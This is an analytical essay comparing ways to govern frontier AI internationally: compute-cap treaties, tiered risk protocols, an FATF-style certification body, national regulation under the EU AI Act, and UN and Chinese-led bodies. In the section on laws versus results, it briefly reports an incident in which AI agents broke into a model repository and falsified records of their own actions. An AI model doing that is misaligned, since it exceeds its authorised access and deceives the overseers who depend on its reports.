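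An AI treaty could still copy the exemption procedure's default, which sets the limit at zero unless the parties agree otherwise. The country that wants an exception therefore has to prove its case and win support for it. If negotiations fail, the ban applies in full.

### AI proposals that leave the decision with governments

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a treaty whose first phase comes close to this model. The treaty would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards, such as outside audits and information security, for systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as training methods improve.

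However, under their text the conference would only "review" the threshold and "discuss" changes. The text contains no voting rule and does not make the conference's decisions binding on the parties. Gruszczynski's reasoning about the tobacco convention implies that such a conference could not impose a lower cap on a state that refused it. The Montreal Protocol avoids this doubt by specifying who must agree to a decision and stating that it binds all parties.

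The definition of a FLOP could cause similar trouble. Miotti and Wasil count only 32-bit operations, although developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers of 16 or 8 bits. A literal reading of the treaty would leave most of that work out of the total. The Montreal Protocol has an equivalent problem because it multiplies the quantity of each gas by a number for the damage the gas does to ozone, but its parties can correct those numbers by adjustment. An AI conference would need the same power over how inspectors count operations.

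Government control is also meant to be temporary in the Geneva treaty. The parties promise to negotiate an international agency that would adjust both thresholds itself. The agency could lift the upper threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Once the agency existed, the treaty would be closer to MIRI's drafts.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty of its own. Developers exceeding a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, says the treaty should ideally cover military as well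 as civilian models and would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective.

The treaty is conditional because the pause depends on what the institutes find, so governments would agree in advance to a restriction that might never apply. This could make the treaty easier to sign than an immediate ban. It also moves the hardest decision from ministers to the institutes. Because the institutes belong to governments, states keep more control than they would under an independent secretariat, but each institute may come under pressure to protect its own country's companies. If the American institute wanted a pause and the Chinese one did not, the outcome would depend on the network's voting rule.

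Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the political decision from the technical one most clearly. They propose a framework convention with a conference of the parties and, as an early priority, a protocol on AI safety. States dealt with ozone in the same order, making general commitments in 1985 and setting limits in 1987. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of framework conventions for AI, observes that very few AI proposals had considered treaty design.

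Under the safety protocol, a council of governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of AI system. The estimate would place that type in one of four tiers. Systems with negligible risk to global safety would need no international rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards. Riskier systems could be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until better safety methods existed.

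Suppose the council won't accept a yearly risk of catastrophe above one in 10,000. The commission studies a planned type of model, and its members' estimates range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise relying on the most conservative estimate when scientists disagree, here one in 1,000. By that estimate, the model would be too dangerous to build, even though some of the experts put the risk at a tenth of the council's limit.

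In this example the commission's estimate has the effect of a ban, although the commission is only supposed to advise. The experts effectively decide if a model moves to a higher tier as soon as the commission revises its estimate. Requiring the council to approve the move first would keep governments in control, but they could then delay an unwelcome finding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues assign the tiers to the council and regular updates of the estimates to the commission, and a final text would have to specify which step changes a developer's obligations. They also accept that scientists do not yet have reliable methods for estimating such risks.

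### Whether ozone is a fair comparison

The main objection to the Montreal precedent is that ozone was an easier problem. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, substitutes could do the same jobs, and the technology changed slowly enough for panels to report every few years. Cass-Beggs and colleagues regard existing treaties as only partial models for AI, which they concede may differ from all earlier subjects of cooperation. States have strong incentives to break commitments on AI, compliance is hard to verify, and there is little margin for error.

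Defenders of the precedent reply that the Protocol also looked weak at the start. In 1987 it required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, which the parties could cancel. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC consumption in developed countries by 1996. They tightened the limits as the evidence and substitutes improved, and allowed exemptions where there were no substitutes. On this view, an AI treaty could start with notification and a high cap, and governments would accept stricter rules once they trusted the panels and each other.

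The number of producers is the weakest part of the objection. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so AI also has few places where controls could work. Having few producers did not guarantee compliance with the ozone treaty, since illegal CFC-11 production reappeared in the 2010s.

The difference in substitutes is more serious. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, and chemical companies could profit from selling the replacement. A company that has to train a smaller model gets a less capable product. The closest substitute is a training method that achieves the same abilities with less computation. Better substitutes made the ozone treaty's limits easier to tighten, but better training methods would make it more urgent to tighten a compute cap, because they allow more capable models under the same cap.

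Speed is the other real difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in the four years that the Protocol allows between assessments. Even a single adjustment takes about 14 months from the circulation of the proposal to its entry into force, during which the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 3.6.

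Negotiators could shorten these periods without taking the vote away from governments. The Protocol's parties meet every year and can also hold extraordinary meetings. In March 2004, delegates from 114 governments held one in Montreal and settled disputed exemptions for methyl bromide in three days, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on environmental negotiations. An AI treaty could require a meeting within days of an expert warning and make the meeting's decisions effective immediately. But governments would still have to agree before anything changed, and they can put off a decision even when they meet regularly. In November 2025, IISD reported, the Protocol's parties adopted 20 decisions but postponed several others, including one on the organisation of the technology panel.

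## The case for a standards body founded without a treaty

Governments could avoid the delays of treaty-making by founding a standards body with a political declaration. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for this in *Foreign Affairs* (2026). He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but he thinks governments could set up a standards body within months.

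Participating countries would create the body at a summit or through a declaration by ministers. Its members would adopt safety standards together, and each government would write them into its own regulations. The body would certify the countries that met the standards, name those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. Trager's examples of standards include compulsory safety tests by outsiders and a ban on models that pose serious biological risks. Developers could use AI to build the next generation of AI only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process.

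The penalty for falling short of the standards would be exclusion from trade. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chain ran through a poorly regulated country, and could stop selling that country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

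### Certifying countries instead of companies

The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and territories with their own regulators. A certified jurisdiction would have to license the most capable models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. The paper suggests requiring a licence for any such model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's drafts would ban training, and for any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Trager and colleagues expected the FLOP figure to need adjusting over time. They left out military AI because they thought progress there would be slower.

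International agreements often fail at enforcement because each government would rather let another bear the cost of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification. To keep its certificate, a country would need a law restricting AI trade with uncertified countries. An offender that lost its certificate would then face these restrictions unless governments changed their laws. They concede that if a large market left, other countries might drop their restrictions and the agreement might collapse.

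As evidence that trade penalties work, the paper cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Because the study covered treaties, it is better evidence for trade penalties than for founding a body without a treaty. To support founding one that way, Trager and colleagues point to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections and which governments set up without a treaty, and to ICANN, the private non-profit that runs the internet's domain name system.

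### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

Trager's most detailed example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF published its 40 recommendations less than a year later, in April 1990, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force FATF*. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

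The FATF checks governments and leaves national regulators to inspect banks. In a mutual evaluation, assessors examine whether a country's laws match the recommendations and whether its authorities apply them effectively. The members then adopt the report at a plenary meeting, and the FATF publishes it after a further check for quality and consistency. In the current round, each country also receives a roadmap of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026).

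Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to correct their weaknesses by set dates, and the black list is for the most serious cases. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that neither list has legal force in the United States, where banks' duties come from American law.

| Status | What the FATF asks of other countries | Who has this status after October 2026 |
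|---|---|---|
| Grey list | To take the weaknesses into account when assessing risk, with no automatic extra checks on every customer | 18 countries and territories, including Vietnam, Kenya and Kuwait |
| Black list, extra checks | Closer scrutiny of customers and transactions, in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Active measures to protect the financial system | Iran and North Korea |

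Côte d'Ivoire recently left the FATF's grey list. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, the FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to an action plan on bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 the FATF found the plan substantially complete, which allowed assessors to visit the country and check that the reforms were working and could last. The plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All four must keep working with their regional bodies to maintain their reforms.

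Private banks impose most of the economic penalty. In Trager's account, a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. Many banks therefore stop doing business in blacklisted countries, while grey-listing raises costs and discourages investment. According to allAfrica, leaving the list may ease checks on Ivorian transactions but does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more foreign capital.

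### The rules of October 2001

Supporters often cite the FATF's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then, its mandate covered only money laundering. FATF's *20 years* describes how members extended it to terrorist financing immediately after the attacks and added eight special recommendations, and later a ninth. *FATF Publications*, a list from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, dates the first eight to October 2001, at most about seven weeks after the attacks. Investment Executive's *FATF to help combat terrorism* reported at the time that the new rules committed members to freeze and confiscate terrorist assets, report suspicious transactions linked to terrorism and help other countries' investigations.

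No treaty procedure that requires ratification could have produced binding rules as quickly. But the attacks had given the members an unusually strong common purpose, which members might lack in a dispute about a compute threshold. The FATF has revised its recommendations much more slowly at other times. CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a page from Belgium's financial intelligence unit, lists revisions in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2012, two to nine years apart.

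Countries also have to implement a standard after it is adopted. Suppose an AI standards body lowers its licensing threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP in January. A country whose regulator can set the number by order might comply by February. Another country, whose parliament wrote the old number into a statute, needs a new law. Until it passes one, a developer there can train a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP without a licence. Founding the body by declaration avoids ratification, but the same parliament may still have to act. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, an adjustment binds every party from a fixed date, even if national laws have not yet changed.

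If the second country does nothing, the body has to find this out, agree a plan with the government and eventually withdraw its certificate. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the grey list, and a compute threshold could become badly outdated in that time.

### Why supporters prefer this model

Part of Trager's case is that governments would not have to ratify anything or let foreign inspectors into their companies, whereas most members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty must admit inspectors to their nuclear facilities. The body could easily check a country's rules because laws are public. For example, its staff could read American laws and executive orders to learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, without visiting the companies.

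Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has made a similar argument from experience. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) compares AI companies to banks and rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control. Both banks and AI companies compete across borders and can create dangers that no single institution can contain. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a government that restrains its own companies has the same problem. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world.

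She concedes that the FATF is far from perfect but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for ratification. She says more than 120 countries have adopted its cryptocurrency rules, which she helped to shape. She would start a system for governing AI with broad commitments on risks that most countries already recognise, and judge countries and companies by results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months.

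Wagman wants expert panels from the public and private sectors to assess companies as well as states, a difference from Trager's plan that affects its main selling point. A panel can read a law from anywhere, but it needs information from inside a company to judge whether that company's safety measures work. Trager's body would get some of this information from cloud providers, which could report how much computing power their customers use, and from agreements with leading developers. Both sources depend on companies to report honestly, or on national regulators to make them.

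### Good laws and poor results

A country can pass every law that a standards body asks for and still regulate badly, so the FATF assesses 11 outcomes as well as the laws themselves. In October 2026 its president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. These governments often lack trained staff and money, so the figure is not proof of bad faith, but it does show that a commitment to the standards can be poor evidence of their effect.

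Even the benefits of good compliance are unclear. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), a group of public authorities, banks and civil society organisations, discussed the question at a summit in October 2026. According to its report, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while authorities confiscate little and nobody measures how much crime the rules prevent. The FATF has clearly changed what governments write into law, so Trager's claim that it has been very effective in changing how states behave is easier to support than a claim that it has reduced money laundering.

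The gap between laws and results could be more dangerous in AI. Trager opens his article with an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, and found a way to falsify records of what they had done. If a law required OpenAI to report incidents, an assessor could not tell from the law whether the company's records were true. Trager and colleagues partly addressed this in 2023 by suggesting that the organisation monitor companies directly for any state that asked. That would help countries with few experts, but it would also bring back foreign inspectors.

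### Costs for countries outside the centre

Banks can punish a listed country more than the FATF intends. The FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, and it warns that controls on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home. A bank may still find it cheaper to close accounts than to examine each one, a practice bankers call de-risking. GCFFC attributes it partly to legal uncertainty. The plenary cannot correct it by adjusting a list, because each bank decides for itself.

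Cloud companies could behave in the same way. If renting chips to an unlicensed developer could cost a company its own licence, it might refuse all customers from a country whose certificate was in doubt. Universities and hospitals there could lose access along with the few developers the rule was meant to stop. A body that copied the FATF could reduce this risk by stating which uses needed no certificate. It could also tailor its assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they could begin with the most important reforms. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reported that the FATF plenary agreed to introduce such assessments in October 2026.

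The FATF's 40 members write standards that about 200 jurisdictions follow. Non-members take part through regional bodies, and FATF (2025) describes an initiative that brings some of them to FATF meetings as guests. Trager and colleagues wanted the AI body's board to include countries without advanced AI industries, as well as technical experts and civil society. They also wanted to reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, because powerful states might otherwise stay out.

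### Whether the United States and China would accept grades

Both countries already accept grades from the FATF. Unbound Medicine's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, an older list of 37 members, includes them both. Members adopted an evaluation of the United States at the October 2026 plenary, and The Tribune said it would be published in December. Neither country seems to consider an outside report on its financial laws an intolerable loss of sovereignty.

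A bad grade affects them much less, however. Listing hurts most countries because their banks rely on American banks for access to dollars. The June 2026 grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories, none of them in the G7. An AI body would face a similar imbalance. To punish the United States, its members would have to stop buying American models and chips, and they would probably hesitate to do that over a regulatory failure.

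The great powers also have less in common on AI than on money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that governments might use the organisation to learn about rival countries' companies. Removing inspectors reduces that danger, but data from cloud providers could still reveal the size of a competitor's training runs. China might also fear being excluded for political reasons. The FATF has suspended Russia's membership and, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures*, kept the suspension in place when it appointed Thomson. Trager and colleagues wanted decision-making rules to prevent members from using the AI body for unrelated political ends.

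Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He sees testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, as harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself as harder still. Trager's suggested standards include measures from all three levels, so a body might begin with only the easiest.

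Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose applying similar pressure directly to companies. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accepted pre-release tests and independent audits. This could work even if neither the United States nor China joined, provided the companies valued those markets enough and the governments were willing to do without the best models for a time.

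Governments signed two AI declarations in November 2026, but neither comes close to founding such a body. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to develop common technical standards, and the companies accepted some independent testing, but it remained unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. The United States and China did not sign.

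The other declaration, on secure supply chains for AI, brought together the United States and nine partners, none of which had signed the Paris text. The signatories promise joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, which resembles the trade side of Trager's plan without the safety standards. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokeswoman, asked about the declaration, said her government opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Beijing could raise the same objection to a certification body that began among American allies. At the time, the United States and China were still working on a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but it was not yet operating.

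## The case for national rules and advisory international bodies

Supporters of national control would leave binding limits on AI to national or regional regulators, while international bodies would share evidence, align testing methods and warn of incidents. Some supporters think binding international control would be wrong even if every major power agreed to it. Others might welcome it but expect the United States and China to refuse it for now. A serious accident could change what governments will accept, but it would not resolve the objection of those who oppose international control on principle.

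### Objections in principle

The US government has stated the objection of principle most bluntly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the same month the United States voted against appointing a UN panel of scientists that can only advise. According to The Brussels Times, President Trump preferred a domestic arrangement and in September 2026 brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

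Kratsios contrasted national sovereignty with bureaucratic management. Voters can remove a government that sets a bad limit, but not an international secretariat. A mistaken national rule also does most of its damage in one country, whereas a worldwide cap set too low would hold back useful research everywhere. The United States does accept narrower cooperation, such as its supply-chain declaration with nine partners and its talks with China on incident warnings.

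Sovereignty can also be an argument for international rules, because AI systems built under one country's laws can harm people in another. Barbadians, for example, have no vote on the American laws that govern American AI laboratories. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she said it should, and she also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency.

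National control is not always accountable at home either. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) criticises the United States for governing AI through executive power and company proposals, without a vote in Congress. By his account, a June 2026 executive order took a frontier model off the world market. This shows how fast a national government can act, but foreign users lost the model through a decision their own governments had no part in.

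### A network instead of a central body

Some objections to a central regulator are practical and do not depend on sovereignty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. Developers understand little about how their models work, and outsiders can change a model after release by training it further. No single government or organisation has the expertise to follow all this. Different subjects also need different groups of countries. Allies can cooperate closely on security. A body that includes both the United States and China has less common ground, but rules for military AI are impossible without those two countries.

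Kerry and colleagues therefore want many overlapping bodies, including national safety institutes, standards organisations and groups such as the G7. Some would duplicate each other's work and some would fail, but the rest would carry on, and governments could compare the results. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. They concede that AI raises far more public policy questions than the technical running of the internet does, and note that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

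Duplication is useful for gathering evidence, because one institute may find a dangerous ability that another missed. It works less well for limits on training, because a developer can move a training run to whichever country has the highest cap. The other countries can refuse to buy the finished model, but they cannot stop the developer from training it. A network therefore suits testing and incident reporting better than a cap meant to keep certain models from being built anywhere.

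### Why the United States and China might refuse

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argues that binding agreements are not politically viable for the United States or China at present. The United States can regulate its own AI companies, which include many of the largest, so it has no incentive to accept international constraints on them. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Each government also hopes that superintelligence would give it an advantage its rival could not match. Countries without leading AI companies depend on these two for technology, which makes them less willing to support strict rules.

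The American incentive could change, however. A US law can stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but it cannot stop a Chinese company. If Washington came to see a Chinese model as a danger in itself, and not only as competition, it would have a reason to seek an agreement that also covered Chinese companies.

China's objection depends on how compliance is verified. Inspectors could check a compute cap without seeing model weights. MIRI's drafts also give officials access to training code and data, which would probably meet the resistance Chatham House describes. A treaty limited to counting computation might be easier for China to accept, but it would give the technical body less evidence for revising the cap.

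Chatham House doubts that the UN can help much, because it lacks enforcement powers and its search for consensus tends to weaken a text until nobody objects. The think tank thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, once the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of cooperation.

But its evidence also counts against national regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Most agencies cannot test the leading models independently and rely on what developers report or choose to show them. France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models. Leaving limits to national regulators avoids the need for a treaty,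 but they may be too weak to enforce those limits.

In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi instead responds to the great powers' reluctance by favoring a binding UN treaty with fewer parties, who could then recruit more. Writing in mid-2024, he thought UN negotiations would probably produce binding rules. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted that September, was not binding and led to a scientific panel and a forum for discussion.

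### What the existing bodies can decide

Of the existing arrangements, only the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), a human-rights treaty, has binding obligations on AI risks. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024. The convention sets no compute threshold. Under Article 16, each party assesses for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

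Javadi describes two large concessions in the text. States do not have to apply it to AI used for national security. They can also either apply its provisions directly to private companies or take other measures, an option the United States had wanted. The EU accepted this although its own AI Act gives companies no such exemption.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it in September 2024, but signing did not make them parties. The EU's procedure was still at the proposal stage in June 2025, the date of the European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

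Under Article 23, a conference of the parties can consider amendments and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Parties must report to the conference within two years of joining. An amendment also needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A single government could therefore block the addition of a compute threshold indefinitely.

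The UN General Assembly created two weaker bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, according to UN India. It publishes a yearly summary of the evidence, which, like the reports of the UN's climate panel, may inform policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss that evidence, but it cannot adopt rules. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft of the founding resolution, limited both bodies to non-military AI.

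The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the panel released its preliminary report there, with evidence of human-rights violations and growing harm to women and children. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI governance before. Such a forum gives many more countries a voice than a summit of leading powers does, though they have nothing binding to vote on.

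China has promoted a third organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member state was a founder. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

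WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities. Harmonising can mean anything from comparing national standards to adopting common ones. None of the official summaries mentions a power to bind members, and they do not describe the voting rules or the bodies that would draft a standard. The Kazakh summary describes the organisation as restricted to civilian purposes, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

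The agreement had 38 signatories by November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The site gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree that accepted it, so the site may have confused the two.

| Body | What it can do | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of the parties to the Council of Europe convention | Recommend how to apply the convention, receive reports and consider amendments | Cannot impose an amendment on a party |
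| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence and publish reports | Cannot prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue | Bring governments and others together to discuss evidence and policy | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| WAICO | Promote consistent technical standards, compatible systems and open-source development | No binding power in the official summaries |

None of these bodies can change a compute threshold. Supporters of national control consider this the right division of labour, provided that regulators can update the thresholds themselves.

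### How the European Union changes its threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it defines as those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, including those used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

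A model that crosses the threshold remains legal, but its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission may reject the argument.

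The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary law that the EU's legislators have authorised it to adopt. For example, it might find that developers can now match the abilities of older models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only 4 × 10²⁴, and lower the threshold to that level. It would first consult experts named by the member states. If it adopted the act on 1 March and notified Parliament and the Council of member-state governments the same day, those two bodies would have until 1 June to object. Either could extend the period to 1 September. If neither objected, the new threshold would apply in all 27 countries without a vote in any national parliament.

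Either the European Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, to object. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Nineteen governments could therefore oppose the lower threshold and still have to apply it. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance in a treaty, except that no state can exempt itself by objecting.

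Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power at any time. They granted it for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically for further five-year periods unless either of them objects. This lets the legislators keep control of the delegation without having to approve each new number.

A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission on which models pose systemic risk. It can send the Commission a formal alert about a model below the threshold, and the Commission can then apply the extra duties to that model alone. The Commission can also act without an alert, and it makes the decision in either case. The panel cannot veto a change to the threshold. An outdated threshold is less harmful under this arrangement, because the Commission can apply the duties to an unusually capable model below the threshold before it changes the general rule.

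The threshold can also go up. The Act requires the Commission to keep it in line with the state of the art, and defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, a model that once counted as advanced may stop qualifying, even though it is as dangerous as before. A regulator following this definition might raise the threshold to concentrate on the newest models. MIRI's technical body would instead have to keep its cap below a fixed level of danger.

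The example only partly supports national control. The EU has a common parliament, a court and an executive, and its member states have agreed that a majority can bind them. The procedure is therefore also evidence that states can share binding power over a technical limit, though few other groups of countries have similar institutions. The Act covers foreign developers that sell their models in the EU, but it cannot stop a company from training a model elsewhere and keeping it off the European market. Chatham House adds that other countries have so far been slow to copy the EU's rules.

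### Guterres's call for a common framework

Guterres made the opposing case at the end of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Independent and credible oversight would support the framework, which would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another.

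He argued that current protections are fragmented and that governments are often trying to catch up with the technology. Power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people. In his view, only the UN has the legitimacy to lead the response, because every country has a seat there.

Many countries would struggle to regulate AI alone. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. A government without such a team gains little from the freedom to write its own rules unless others share their tests and experts. Guterres has proposed a fund to build this capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration named no donors,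 according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

The UN chief's proposal is more modest than a treaty with binding limits, which the summit did not aim to adopt. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming a single model for every country. Supporters of national control could accept common test methods and shared incident reports if countries could still take different approaches.

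Independent oversight is harder to reconcile with their position. If an evaluator found a model unsafe and the developer's government disagreed, the evaluator would need either the power to act or a way to put pressure on that government. Guterres's outline does not specify which. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, eleven months before his deadline.

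## How fast treaty bodies change technical rules

The case for letting a technical body change AI limits depends partly on how slowly governments act when they make the decision themselves. Other treaties provide examples with known dates. After a problem appears, somebody has to propose a rule, the responsible body has to adopt it, and the rule then has to become binding. Ratification and tacit acceptance mainly affect how long the last step takes, and do little to make governments propose or agree on a rule sooner.

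### Shipping before and after tacit acceptance

Shipping offers the clearest comparison because the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has used both a slow and a fast procedure for the same subject. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for the construction and equipment of merchant ships. Under the 1960 version, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, an amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, including two thirds of the governments on the Maritime Safety Committee, IMO's main body for ship safety. The convention had needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, including seven from countries with at least a million gross tons of shipping each.

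Governments adopted amendments in six years between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. As more states joined the convention, an amendment needed more acceptances. With 45 parties, for example, it would have needed at least 30, twice as many as the original convention had needed. The 1960 text also allowed governments to declare an amendment so important that any party refusing it would lose its membership. But a party had until a year after the amendment entered into force to accept it, so the threat gave parties no reason to accept early.

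In 1974, governments adopted a new convention that included all the amendments. It entered into force in May 1980, about 14 years after they adopted the first amendments.

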